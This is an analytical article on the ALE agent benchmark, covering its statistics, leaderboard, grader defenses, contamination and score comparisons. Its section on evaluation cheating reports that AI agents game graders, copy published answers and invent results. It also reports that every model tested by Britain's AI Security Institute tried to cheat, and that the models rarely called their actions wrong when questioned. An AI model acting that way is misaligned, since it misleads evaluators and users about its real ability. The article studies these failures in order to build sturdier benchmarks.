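A result of 0% also doesn't mean that an agent is incapable of such work. The standard error formula doesn't help here, because it gives an error of zero when the observed pass rate is zero. A better method is to ask how high the agent's true pass rate could be before 38 failures in a row became implausible. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of failing all 38 tasks is (1 − *p*)³⁸, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 7.6%. An agent that would pass one in every 14 tasks of this difficulty would still have about a 6% chance of failing all 38.

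Press coverage emphasized this tier, where the mainstream agents' average pass rate was below 1%. That average is more reliable than any single agent's score of zero because it combines many runs, but all those runs used the same 38 tasks, including any that are faulty.

### What the ± values measure

Some of the mean scores in the June results come with a ± value. Codex with GPT-5.5, for example, scores 64.7 ± 2 on Near-Term and 36.0 ± 3 on Full-Spectrum. The ± 2 does not mean that Codex's real ability on work like the Near-Term tasks is between about 63 and 67.

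The ± value is a standard deviation that Sun and colleagues estimated from three independent runs. It reflects how much results vary when the same agent tries again, for instance because the agent chooses a different method or runs into a different error. The ± value doesn't include variation from the choice of tasks, which is the same in all three runs.

For Codex on Near-Term, the error from the choice of tasks is larger. It depends on how much the scores differ between tasks, and can be estimated roughly from the published figures. The error would be smallest if Codex had scored 0.43 on every task it failed, and largest if those scores had all been close to either 0 or 1. With 67 tasks, the standard error is about 3.4 points in the first case and 5.8 in the second, both well above 2 points.

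Three runs are also very few for estimating a standard deviation. If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate. None of the pass rates has a ± value, and many agents have none at all because the team had the budget to repeat only some configurations.

Repeated runs did affect Codex's pass rates, however. Its 38.1% on Near-Term corresponds to 25.5 of 67 tasks, and a single run would give a whole number, so the figure must be an average over several runs. ALE-Claw's 32.8% is exactly 22 tasks and could come from a single run. An average is more reliable than a single run, but a reader can't easily tell from the table which figures are averages.

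The kind of error that matters depends on the question. A developer needs repeated runs to find out whether a new version of a harness does better on these particular tasks. Someone choosing an agent for other work needs to know how the results would change with other tasks, which repeated runs of the same tasks can't measure.

### The current standings

In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the v1.1 leaderboard, which uses the revised set of 122 tasks. Three newer models have since overtaken it, according to a list that Snorkel AI publishes beside its archived results. The list doesn't include mean scores.

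| Model | Pass rate | Tasks passed | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 47.5% | 58 | No figure |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 46.9% | About 57 | No figure |
| Qwen 4 | 46.7% | 57 | No figure |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 56 | 77.4 |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 53 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 53 | 71.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 52 | 73.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41.8% | 51 | 69.8 |

Fable 5.2's 46.9% doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 122. It may be an average over several runs, or the model may have attempted a slightly different number of tasks. Snorkel AI puts a mark beside this result and another beside Qwen 4's, but doesn't explain either mark in the list.

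At these pass rates, the standard error is about 4.5 points. GPT-6.2 Astra passed only five more tasks than the two models with 53 passes, so no paired comparison of single runs could establish that it is better than any of the five models directly below it. GPT-6 Astra, which passed six fewer tasks than GPT-6.2 Astra, would be distinguishable only if it had passed no task that GPT-6.2 Astra failed. The top score probably also reflects some luck, since the highest of several close results is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate.

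The agents also use different harnesses. Gemini 4 Carbon ran in ALE-Claw, Kimi 3.1 Pro in Kimi Code and Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, so even a clear lead could be due to the harness rather than the model.

Farther down the table, pass rate and mean score diverge more than they did for Codex and ALE-Claw. When both ran in Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37 tasks with a mean score of 48.4, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash passed 36 with a mean score of 58.9. On the tasks they did not pass, Sol averaged about 0.26 and MiniMax about 0.42. The leaderboard ranks agents by pass rate, so Sol's one extra pass puts it one place above MiniMax, even though its mean score is 10.5 points lower.

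## Guarding against credit for work not done

An agent can satisfy a grader without doing the job the task describes. It may do this deliberately, such as by looking for the answer, or by accident, when a shortcut produces an acceptable file. In the mold-flow task, for example, an accurate estimate earns the same credit as a result from the solver.

Hamin and Edelman, writing for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice. They divide it into solution contamination, where the agent obtains information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a weakness in the scoring.

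Neither kind requires bad intent. CAISI's *Background* explains that a measurement becomes invalid when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. This is a sensible test for a benchmark because the score is too high either way, which makes an agent that does the work properly look worse by comparison.

ALE's graders catch some invented work. Sun and colleagues attribute 6% of the failures of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 to invented data or results. But they classified only failed tasks, so the figure leaves out any invented result that passed.

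### What each defense stops

ALE hides the reference so that an agent can't copy the answer. Sun and colleagues say that the reference folder is outside the agent's workspace, but they also list it among the four folders on the task's virtual machine. If it is on that machine, only access restrictions keep the agent from reading it. The safest arrangement would be to copy the reference to the machine after the agent has stopped, or not to copy it there at all.

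People can leak the answers too. The reference dataset's terms of use forbid approved researchers from showing the data to an agent during an evaluation, and ALE can exclude violators from the leaderboard.

Missing or incorrectly formatted output scores 0, so an agent can't earn credit with an empty folder or a placeholder. This rule doesn't catch invented numbers in a correctly formatted file.

Gates prevent work that only resembles the reference from earning credit, such as a part with almost the right shape whose toolpath would wreck the machine. In tasks with an AI judge, a gate can reject an unrelated screenshot before the judge assesses its quality.

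Some graders also check that the agent did the work, a test Sun and colleagues call a provenance gate. These gates are the most debatable of ALE's defenses because they apply to the method as well as the result.

Saved files let the team regrade old deliverables after closing a loophole, though they don't stop agents from exploiting it during a run. The team also needs the log of the agent's actions, because a deliverable alone may not show where a number came from. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, outsiders used public logs from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, to assess how far a newly discovered loophole had affected the leaderboard.

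### The chroma-key task

One ALE task involves chroma keying, the film technique of replacing a green background with another. The agent receives a clip of a bird in front of a green screen and a still image of the intended result. It must use the video editor DaVinci Resolve to remove the green, place the bird over a sky, match the composition of the still, and export the video.

The grader samples frames from the video at set points. A gate checks that the bird is intact. The grader then scores quality by comparing outlines with the reference, across the whole frame and in the region around the bird, using the same overlap measure as in the chest X-ray task.

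An unedited copy of the source clip could do well on these measures. The bird would be intact, and its outline could be close to the reference if the framing was similar. A plain green screen and a clear sky both contain few edges, so a comparison of outlines might barely detect the wrong background. The grader therefore also uses a vision model to check that the agent made a real keying edit and did not just submit the source.

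Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0 on this task. The agent used Resolve and exported a plausible video of a bird against the sky, but it had misread the assignment, and its video did not reproduce the relationship between bird and background in the reference. Sun and colleagues don't attribute the score to copying.

This run would have passed a check on whether the agent used the software. Such a check can catch an agent that skipped the work, but the comparison with the reference is still needed to determine whether the work was correct.

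### Does only the outcome count?

In the June talk published by Snorkel AI, Yiyou Sun said the team doesn't care whether an agent uses a graphical program or the command line, so agents that skip the 3D brain viewer can still pass.

The timbre_synthesis task doesn't follow this principle. Its grader requires a screenshot of either a software synthesizer with visible controls or a project in a digital audio workstation, a program for recording and arranging sound. The grader separately checks for signs of real work, such as several tracks, entered notes or controls moved from their starting positions. Sun and colleagues say the purpose is to prove that the agent used the audio software.

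Such a check makes sense when the deliverable can't show how the agent made it and the difference matters to the client. A synthesized sound and a copy of somebody's recording can sound identical, but the client may not have the right to use the copy and has no settings to adjust later. There is less reason to check whether the agent skipped the brain viewer, because the client gets the same measurement either way.

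But the screenshot requirement can also penalize a valid method. An agent could write a program that generates the sound wave directly, as some sound designers do. The result might match the reference and be easy to modify, so the agent should pass if only the outcome counts. But it would fail the gate because it would have no synthesizer window to show.

The screenshot is also fairly weak evidence, because it shows only that a project was open at some point, not that the submitted sound came from it. A screenshot of the existing project that Claude Code found in the orchestral transcription task would have looked convincing even if Claude Code had not transcribed the music.

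ALE's skeletal animation task has a better check. Its grader replays the agent's editable project and compares the result with the submitted video. In a sound task, the agent could similarly submit an audio project or a program, and the grader could regenerate the sound from it. This would check that the agent's work produces the submitted sound, without requiring one kind of software.

Some tasks are meant to test skill with a particular program and can legitimately require it, but their instructions should say so. CAISI advises evaluators to state all the rules they intend to enforce and no others, because loose rules permit cheating and strict ones can block methods that a professional would use. CAISI's own instructions for a test on known software vulnerabilities were too strict. They forbade looking up additional information, although human researchers would often download the program's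 source code, so CAISI rewrote the rule to allow such downloads.

### Answers on the public web

Hiding the reference doesn't help much if the answer is published elsewhere. Sun and colleagues say that public papers, datasets and standards can supply a task's inputs or its reference. An agent with web access might then find the answer during the run, even if it never appeared in the model's training data.

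Other benchmarks have had this problem. CAISI describes internet access as a common cause of solution contamination, and Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* names online solutions as the most frequent loophole in its tests of command-line work. Scale AI found that scores fell by about 15% when it blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks it was testing. ALE's references are also on Hugging Face, but access to them requires manual approval.

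An agent can use public data without cheating. In one ALE task, it has to download records of lung cancer patients from a public archive and compare the survival of those with and without a mutation in the KRAS gene. But copying the survival figures from a published paper would defeat the purpose of the task, because a researcher with new patients would have no paper to copy from.

Turning off the internet would make this task impossible. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, but its cybersecurity tests allow software installation and access to approved websites. ALE could use similar lists of approved sites, so that an agent on the lung cancer task could reach the patient archive and little else. Such lists would be harder to use for a task such as researching a company, where choosing sources is part of the work. For these tasks, an expert could change the question slightly so that the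 published answer no longer helps, for example by asking about a period or group that no publication covers.

### Grading on a machine the agent has used

The 11.5% of public workflows that ALE grades on the task's virtual machine have a different weakness, because the agent may have controlled that machine for hours. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) lists poor separation between agent and grader as one of eight recurring flaws in agent benchmarks.

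An agent could interfere with grading by accident. If it changes a setting in PowerMill to finish its toolpath, the same setting might affect the simulation that later grades the part.

ALE limits the risk by uploading its grading scripts only after the agent has finished. But the scripts still rely on programs that were on the machine throughout the run. Grading on a fresh virtual machine, with only the deliverable copied to it, would be safer. ALE already creates an identical starting state for every run, so this would mainly require some extra time and possibly another software license. For the 10-K task, which needs no special software, ALE could move the grading to the host.

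A fresh machine wouldn't remove every risk, because some deliverables are programs that the grader has to run. The grader must keep these programs away from the code that calculates the score, wherever they run.

### How common are these flaws?

ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that an audit of ten popular agent benchmarks, using a 43-item checklist, found shortcuts or impossible tasks in seven of them.

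Wang and colleagues tested whether such flaws could produce high scores. They built BenchJack, an automated system that looks for ways to earn the highest possible score without doing the tasks. It succeeded to some extent on all ten benchmarks they examined, and on nine it reached nearly perfect scores without solving a single task. It found 219 distinct flaws. The work comes from Berkeley, and two of its authors, Dawn Song and Qiuyang Mang, also contributed to ALE.

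These results show what a determined attacker could do, not how much cheating has inflated published scores. They also show that many of the flaws can be repaired. Wang and colleagues used BenchJack in alternating rounds of attack and repair on four benchmarks without fatal design flaws. The share of tasks it could exploit fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and two of the benchmarks, WebArena and OSWorld, had no exploitable tasks left within three rounds.

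In ordinary runs, successful cheating seems to be much rarer. CAISI searched its old logs and found it in 0.1% to 4.8% of them, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating. Hamin and Edelman treat these figures as lower bounds. The highest figure came from the software vulnerability test, where several models had found loopholes in the same few tasks, so one badly built task can benefit many agents.

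Attempts to cheat are more common. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to search its cybersecurity tests for them, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined had tried to cheat. Among the five models whose rates appear in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI reviews the logs by hand, so to the best of its knowledge no attempt affected its published results.

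Those rates may not apply to ALE because a cybersecurity test, unlike a spreadsheet task, requires the agent to break into systems. But even a low rate could affect ALE's ranking. An agent that earned undeserved passes on 2% of its runs on the revised set would gain two or three passes, enough to lift GPT-6 Astra, with 52 passes, above Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5, with 53 each.

Asking the agents wouldn't be enough to establish whether they did the work. When AISI questioned models about their attempts, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

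### Has anyone audited ALE's graders?

Sun and colleagues report no audit of ALE's own graders. Experts check whether the grading bounds are too loose, and Sun said in the June talk that engineers stress-test each task. These checks should catch some loopholes, but Wang and colleagues recommend a different test before release, in which someone actively tries to get a high score without doing the work. Wang and colleagues' audit appeared in May, a month before ALE.

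The one outside check so far comes from Centific, an AI company that built a tool to read the logs ALE saves. Centific's *ALE Trust Layer* applies the tool to nine agent configurations without changing their official scores. Dalmia, who describes the tool for the company, says that an early pilot found passes that agents had gamed, scores that were too generous, and false claims about completed work. Centific has an interest in showing that its tool finds problems, and the pilot doesn't establish how common such problems are, but its findings still give the ALE team good reason to look for them.

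Other benchmark teams have published the problems they found. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in May. Most of the agents it retested then scored higher, one by 12.1%, so agents had also been losing credit they deserved. Mercor removed scores from the APEX-Agents leaderboard after discovering in early July that models were scattergunning, and released its corrected version in September.

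When the ALE team classified Claude Code's failed runs, it had an AI model examine the logs and cite evidence for every claim. The same procedure could be used to check the runs that passed for undeserved credit. The best agent in June passed only about 36 public tasks, so one person spending an hour on each could review them all in a week.

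## Hidden tasks, rotation and the risk of training to the test

An agent that looks up an answer during a run usually leaves traces in its log. An unfair advantage gained earlier, while developers were training the model or adjusting the harness, is harder to detect.

One such advantage is contamination, where the model's training data included tasks or answers from the benchmark. A model that has memorized the correct pressures for a mold-flow project can write them down without running the solver. Another is overfitting, where developers have tuned an agent to a known set of tasks, even if they never saw the answers. They might run the public tasks repeatedly and keep every change that raises the score, until the agent does much better on those tasks than on similar ones.

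Sun and colleagues use "contamination" to cover overfitting as well, but the two problems need different defenses. Hiding the answers prevents some contamination but does little against overfitting, because developers can overfit with only the tasks and a score.

### What developers can see

Anyone can download the prompts and input files of the public tasks, so they can easily end up in the web data that companies collect for training. The reference answers are better protected. The terms of use for the reference dataset forbid training on the answers or passing them on, and the ALE team logs who gets access. Few people seem to have the answers. Hugging Face counted nine downloads of the reference dataset in one month, and 27 of the task data archive, which also contains the answers.

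Some answers were public before ALE existed. Apple's 2024 balance sheet appears in many documents that could be in a model's training data. Two tasks in the Last-Exam tier are called obermeyer_bias_reproduction and ff5_public_reconstruction, which suggests that the agent has to reproduce published findings or data. A model might have memorized the figures from the original publications.

Developers can also read the public grading code, including its gates, weights and tolerances. The summary of the terms of use doesn't forbid developers from using ALE scores to choose between versions of a harness. Sun and colleagues even recommend the Near-Term tier for "rapid iteration" and short-term competition on the leaderboard.

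Choosing the highest-scoring version inflates the score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer tests 20 such versions on the Near-Term tasks, and their mean scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, about the same as for repeated runs of Codex. On average, the highest score would be 3.7 points above the true level. Running that version again would correct this error.

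The developer needs different tasks to detect overfitting, because rerunning the same ones would not reveal it. If a new instruction helps the agent avoid a mistake in one program's export menu, the agent will do better every time on the task that uses that menu, even if the instruction doesn't help anywhere else.

### The private pool

In June, the ALE team published 150 instances, about a tenth of the total, and kept 1,017 in the private pool. The team plans to move private tasks into the public set at regular intervals and retire old ones. Snorkel AI says the interval is about six months.

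In the June talk that Snorkel AI transcribed, an audience member asked whether people could fine-tune a model on ALE's tasks. Sun answered, "Yes, and people will," but argued that their scores would drop on the next batch of tasks.

Six months is long enough in AI development to weaken that deterrent. OpenAI's entries on the ALE leaderboards went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra between June and early December. A company could tune a model to the current tasks, lead the leaderboard for months, and replace the model before the tasks changed.

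If the team replaced 150 tasks in each rotation, the 1,017 private tasks would last for almost seven rotations, or more than three years. However, Snorkel AI says that many tasks are private because they require private data or licensed software, so the team may be unable to publish some of them. The planned expansion to 5,000 tasks would give the team more tasks to rotate in.

Rotation also works better with new workflows than with new instances of old ones. Sun and colleagues describe a mold-flow task based on project 230057, and Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard page shows a sample mold-flow task based on project 220089. Numbers memorized from one project would be useless for the other, but the same script could set up the simulation and extract the results for both. An agent tuned to this procedure would therefore keep its advantage if one task replaced the other.

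### Private tasks and the AI companies

Private tasks are unpublished, but a company whose model attempts one may still receive its contents. An agent based on a commercial model sends the task's instructions, and whatever it reads from the input files, to the servers that run the model. The ALE team has already run Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 on the full task pool. A company's agreement with the team determines whether it may store this material or train on it.

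The team also shares complete run records with AI companies. Sun said in the talk that the companies use them to find out where their models fail. But a record contains the instructions, the agent's steps and sometimes a correct result, which is almost everything a company would need to train a model on that task.

Sun did not say whether the shared records include private tasks. If they do, sharing them undermines the private pool. The team could avoid this by sharing only records from public tasks, or from private tasks it no longer plans to use.

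ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, states the stricter principle that the test taker must not know what the test will be. It publishes some tasks but considers it essential to keep its evaluation datasets private.

### Has the first rotation happened?

The first rotation was due around December 2026, and there is no sign that it has happened. Snorkel AI doesn't describe the revised set of 122 tasks as a rotation and gives no date for one.

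Many of the tasks also seem to come from the June set. Snorkel AI lists eight sample tasks for the revised set, and five were also samples for the June set, including the 10-K task and one on diagnosing a failing payment system. A sixth, a circuit-board layout, appears in the June results that Sun and colleagues published. Eight samples are too few to estimate how many of the 122 tasks are new, but a set meant to expose overfitting would need mostly unfamiliar tasks.

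### Do leaderboard scores come from private tasks?

Snorkel AI says that "held-out private tasks score the official leaderboard", but on the same page it describes the leaderboard as an evaluation of 122 public tasks.

The pass rates are consistent with scoring on the public set. All 15 on the page correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 122. For example, 36.1% is 44 tasks and 5.7% is seven. Only about one in eight percentages with one decimal place matches a whole number of tasks this way, so 15 matches would be extremely unlikely if the scores came from the 1,017 private tasks. The older leaderboard also fits the public set, since its top score, 38.2%, is 58 of the 152 tasks that Sun and colleagues evaluated.

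The published scores therefore measure performance on tasks that every developer could study. The sentence about private tasks probably describes a plan. Neither Snorkel AI nor Sun and colleagues give separate scores on private tasks for the agents on the leaderboard.

### The representativeness test

Sun and colleagues tested whether the public set is a fair sample of the whole collection. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on the whole collection and compared its pass rate in each group of industries with its pass rate for the same group in the public set. The correlation was 0.89, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship.

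The result is good evidence that this agent usually did well overall in the fields where it did well on public tasks. It doesn't show that the two sets are equally difficult, because a constant difference in pass rates doesn't affect a correlation. If an agent passed 5%, 10% and 20% of the public tasks in three fields and 15%, 20% and 30% of the full pool, the correlation would be 1 even though the public tasks were much harder.

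In most groups, the agent had a higher pass rate on the full pool than on the public set, because a larger share of the private tasks are at the Near-Term level. The public set therefore shows which fields are easier or harder, but not how difficult the full pool is. Sun and colleagues' conclusion that it "faithfully reflects" the full pool's difficulty is only partly right.

The correlation of 0.89 is also imprecise. It is based on only 13 groups, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.97. Opus 4.7 in Claude Code passed only about 20 public tasks, or one or two per group on average, so a single pass could change a group's rate considerably. Such random errors usually weaken a correlation, which makes 0.89 more impressive, but one or two very easy groups could also account for much of the correlation.

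The full pool includes the public tasks, so the test partly compares them with themselves. If the pool consisted of the 150 public and 1,017 private instances, the public ones made up 13% of it. Their share could be much larger in a small group. Comparing the public tasks only with the private ones would have avoided the overlap.

Sun and colleagues ran only one agent, so their test can't show whether the public set ranks agents in the same order as the full pool. It also provides little evidence about overfitting after the release, because Opus 4.7 was finished before developers could study the public tasks. The test is more useful as a baseline for later agents.

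### Why the scores have risen

The best pass rate rose from 24.0% in June to 47.5% on the revised set by early December. Agents that appear more than once on the leaderboards make it possible to divide this increase of 23.5 points into rough parts:

| Comparison | Pass rate | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5, June result and later listing on the original set | 24.0% to 26.6% | 2.6 |
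| From that agent to Claude Code with Opus 5.5, both on the original set | 26.6% to 38.2% | 11.6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5, from the original set to the revised one | 38.2% to 43.4% | 5.2 |
| From that agent to GPT-6.2 Astra, both on the revised set | 43.4% to 47.5% | 4.1 |

Newer agents account for 15.7 points, or two thirds of the increase. The other third is the difference between two scores for the same model and harness, so a newer model can't explain it. It seems to come mostly from the change of tasks. Kimi K3 gained even more from that change than Opus 5.5 did, rising from 28.3% to 35.2% in the same harness. Random variation could shift each of these differences by several points.

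The 15.7 points could come from better models, tuning to the public tasks, or both. Results on other benchmarks suggest that better models explain a good part. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have the two highest pass rates on the original ALE set. They also hold the top two places on Snorkel AI's lists for Senior SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, and Terminal-Bench-Science, which uses scientists' own workflows. Tuning to ALE alone would not produce those results, although companies could be tuning to several benchmarks at once.

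The increase is also spread across the tiers. Opus 5.5 passed 53.7% of the Near-Term tasks, compared with 38.1% for the best agent in June, and 15.8% of the Last-Exam tasks, compared with 2.6%, which is six of the hardest tasks instead of one. If developers had tuned mainly to the easier Near-Term tasks, most of the improvement should have been in that tier. The results are therefore evidence against tuning to one tier, but not against tuning to the whole public set, since all three tiers are public.

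There is no published evidence that any company has trained on ALE's tasks, but Sun expects it. Sun describes a familiar cycle in which leading labs adopt a benchmark, collect training data to do better on it, and announce record scores.

### How to separate skill from tuning

The most informative comparison would be between the same agent's public and private scores. US evaluators at CAISI made a similar comparison for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the model was competitive on the benchmarks that DeepSeek, its developer, had reported but did worse on a held-out set that CAISI had committed to in advance. Overfitting can cause such a gap, but so can a held-out set that tests different skills.

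ALE has this problem too, because its private tasks are easier on average. Suppose an agent from before the release passes 13% of the public tasks and 20% of the private ones, while a new agent passes 45% of both. The new agent's equal scores aren't reassuring, because it should have done better on the easier private tasks. The team could address this by matching public and private tasks by field and difficulty, then running both old and new agents on them. If the new agents' advantage over the old ones is much larger on the public tasks, tuning or contamination is the likely reason.

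The division into workflows and instances could help to tell those two apart:

| Tasks used for the test | Do memorized answers help? | Does tuning to known procedures help? |
|---|---|---|
| Public instances | Yes | Yes |
| Private instances of public workflows | No | Yes |
| Private instances of new workflows | No | Much less |

The machining workflow, with its 18 workpieces, would suit this test. If an agent did well on a public workpiece but badly on comparable private ones, it might have memorized something about the public one. If it did well on all 18 but badly on other kinds of machining, its developers might have tuned it to this workflow. Results from one workflow would be weak evidence, so the team would need to look for the same pattern across many.

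These comparisons would also test Sun's view that saturation, where agents pass nearly every task, would be welcome. In the talk, Sun acknowledged that a high score doesn't always mean a model is good, but argued that if the workflows are real, saturation would mean agents can do the work. That follows only if the skill carries over to jobs outside the benchmark. A factory gains little from an agent that can machine 18 known parts, even if all 18 came from real production. Sun said the most interesting research direction is whether training on ALE's tasks improves performance on real workflows.

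At June prices, running one agent on 150 matched private tasks would cost between $450 and $1,500.

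## Why published scores for the same model differ

GPT-5.6 Sol has at least five published ALE results. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced the model in July, reports 53.6 in its text and 52.7% in its results table. Six days later, Berkeley RDI reported a full-pass rate of 30.6%. On the revised task set, Snorkel AI lists a pass rate of 30.3% and a mean score of 48.4. All five could be correct, because they differ in what they measure, which tasks the model attempted, or which settings it used.

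### Pass rates and mean scores

The largest differences come from mixing up the two measures. OpenAI doesn't say which one it used for Sol's score of 53.6, but it puts Sol 13.1 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. That implies 40.5 for Fable 5, which matches the mean score, including partial credit, that Sun and colleagues report for it in Claude Code. Berkeley RDI also describes the 53.6 as an average score. OpenAI doesn't explain why its table has 52.7% instead.

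Sol leads Fable 5 by 13.1 points in mean score and by 8.6 points in pass rate, the share of tasks with full credit (30.6% against 22.0%). In relative terms, the pass-rate lead is slightly larger, because Sol passed 39% more tasks than Fable 5 while its mean score was 32% higher.

Google has published both measures. LLMReference, an index of benchmark results, records a pass rate of 39.5% for Gemini 4 Argon in October and a mean score of 75.8% (an "averaged rubric score") from a Google model card in November. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Argon has a pass rate of 40.2% and a mean score of 69.0, so the change of measure accounts for about 29 of the 36 points between Google's figures.

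LLMReference ranks pass rates and mean scores in a single list. It also shows a rise of 32.6 points between October 23 and November 18, which is exactly the difference between Google's 75.8 and the 43.2 that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, had reported for Kimi 3.1 Pro. Moonshot's figure must be a pass rate, since Snorkel AI lists the model with a pass rate of 43.4% and a mean score of 74.4. Google's figure is a mean score, and it is only 1.4 points higher than Snorkel AI's mean score for Kimi 3.1 Pro.

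### The paper's two versions

The first version of the ALE paper reported a pass rate of 26.2% for Codex with GPT-5.5 and an average of 2.6% for the agents on the hardest tier. The second version changed these figures to 24.0% and "below 1%". Snorkel AI's June article, which includes a leaderboard from June 9, gives the earlier figures, so readers may still find either set.

Sun and colleagues do not list what they changed, but their results show some of the changes. The first version covers 149 tasks, with 59 in Near-Term, 55 in Full-Spectrum and 35 in Last-Exam. The second covers 152 distinct tasks, with 67, 55 and 38 in the same tiers.

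The score dropped mainly because GPT-5.5 passed fewer tasks in the Codex harness, an average of about 36.5 in the second version compared with 39 in the first. The larger total had little effect, since 39 out of 152 would still be 25.7%. GPT-5.5 also passed one or two fewer tasks in each of the other four harnesses.

Adding tasks can't reduce the number that an agent has already passed, so the team must have replaced some tasks, changed some graders, or used results from new runs. If new runs were the only change, each harness would have been about as likely to gain passes as to lose them, and the chance of all five losing passes would have been only about 3%. Changes to the tasks or graders are a more likely explanation.

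In the first version, the harnesses Codex, ALE-Claw and Droid each passed three of the 35 tasks in Last-Exam, the hardest tier, with GPT-5.5. In the second version, ALE-Claw passed one of the tier's 38 tasks and Codex passed none. The team may have moved some easier tasks out of this tier, which would lower its average without any agent doing worse. ALE-Claw's results fit this explanation, because it passed two fewer tasks in Last-Exam but one more in each of the other tiers.

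A different choice of agents doesn't explain the drop. The 2.6% matches the average over all 25 agents in the first version's main results. The 12 agents that Sun and colleagues group as mainstream harnesses averaged 3.4%, so leaving out the others would have raised the figure.

### From about 150 tasks to 122

Snorkel AI doesn't say which tasks the team removed, replaced or repaired to make version 1.1 of the public set. The size of the original set is also slightly uncertain, because Snorkel AI's archived page lists the total as 147 tasks, but the pass rates on that page are consistent with 152.

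Several agents have results on both sets. Each cell gives the pass rate (%) and then the mean score:

| Agent | Effort setting | Original set | Revised set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | Max both times | 38.2 / 63.2 | 43.4 / 71.6 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | None listed | 34.2 / 59.3 | 42.6 / 73.1 |
| Claude Code, MiniMax M3.1 Flash | Max both times | 29.6 / 55.0 | 29.5 / 57.9 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | XHigh, then Max | 30.6 / 53.6 | 30.3 / 48.4 |

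For Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the listed settings are the same on the original and revised task sets. Astra's total running time fell from 146 to 80 hours, or from about 58 to 39 minutes per task. Faster servers or the removal of slow tasks would explain this better than lower effort, because Astra produced almost the same amount of text per task, about 41,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on the original set and 42,000 on the revised one. Opus 5.5's output per task also stayed about the same.

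Astra passed 52 tasks on both sets, so its pass rate rose by 8.4 points only because the total fell from 152 to 122. The simplest explanation for Astra's result would be that the team removed 30 tasks it had failed. Opus 5.5 went from 58 passes to 53, so the team must also have removed or changed tasks that Opus 5.5 had passed, or the agent did worse on some of them in a new run.

The revised set gives more accurate scores if the missing tasks had faulty references or unclear instructions, but it is an easier exam if those tasks were merely difficult.

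The change from old score to new varies by model, so adding a fixed number of points won't convert one into the other. Astra's mean score rose by 13.8 points and MiniMax's by 2.9, while Sol's fell by 5.2 even though it ran at a higher effort setting. The ranking can also change. Opus 5.5's mean score was 3.9 points above Astra's on the original set and is 1.5 points below it on the revised one.

### The same model in another harness

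Sun and colleagues tried to measure how much the harness affects scores. They first ran 12 models in OpenClaw and found pass rates from 4.3% for Grok 4.3 to 21.1% for GPT-5.5, a difference of 16.8 points. They then kept the model fixed and changed the harness. GPT-5.5's pass rate ranged from 19.1% to 24.0% across five harnesses, a difference of 4.9 points, and Claude Opus 4.7's ranged from 13.2% to 20.4% across three, a difference of 7.2 points. They conclude that the choice of model matters roughly three times as much as the choice of harness.

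This ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses Sun and colleagues compared. Their 12 models include some weak ones, but they describe the harnesses as competitive. In the first version's results, the five best models in OpenClaw scored within 7.7 points of each other, and Opus 4.7's score varied by 7.4 points across its three harnesses. For a company choosing among leading models, the harness may therefore matter about as much as the model.

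GPT-5.4 isn't in the harness comparison, but its scores varied even more between harnesses. In the first version of the paper, it passed 22.3% of tasks in OpenClaw, 12.8% in ALE-Claw and 7.4% in Codex. It was half a point behind GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw and almost 19 points behind in Codex. A setup fault could explain the Codex result, which is surprisingly low given that OpenAI makes both the model and the harness. A reader who saw only the Codex scores would greatly overestimate the difference between the two models.

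A developer's own harness isn't always the best for its model. Opus 4.7 passed 21.5% of tasks in Cursor and 14.1% in Claude Code, although Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the model. In other cases the harness hardly matters. On the revised set, MiniMax M3.1 Flash passed 29.5% in both Codex and Claude Code, and its mean scores differed by one point.

Google's two figures also come from different harnesses. It ran Gemini 4 Argon in ALE-Claw for the October result and in its own Antigravity CLI for the November result. This makes the 75.8 hard to compare even with other mean scores on the revised set, most of which come from other harnesses.

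### Effort settings and the time limit

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before acting. Higher effort usually costs more and takes longer. LLMReference records OpenAI's results for GPT-6.1 Terra on the original task set at five settings:

| Low | Medium | High | XHigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55.9 | 57.6 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 60.0 |

Scores across the effort settings span 4.1 points. High effort scored 0.4 points below medium, a difference that could easily come from chance. GPT-5.6 Sol gained even less from extra effort. According to OpenAI, Sol at medium effort scored 11.4 points higher than Fable 5, which puts Sol at 51.9, 1.7 points below its best result. Sol at medium effort cost about a quarter as much as Fable 5.

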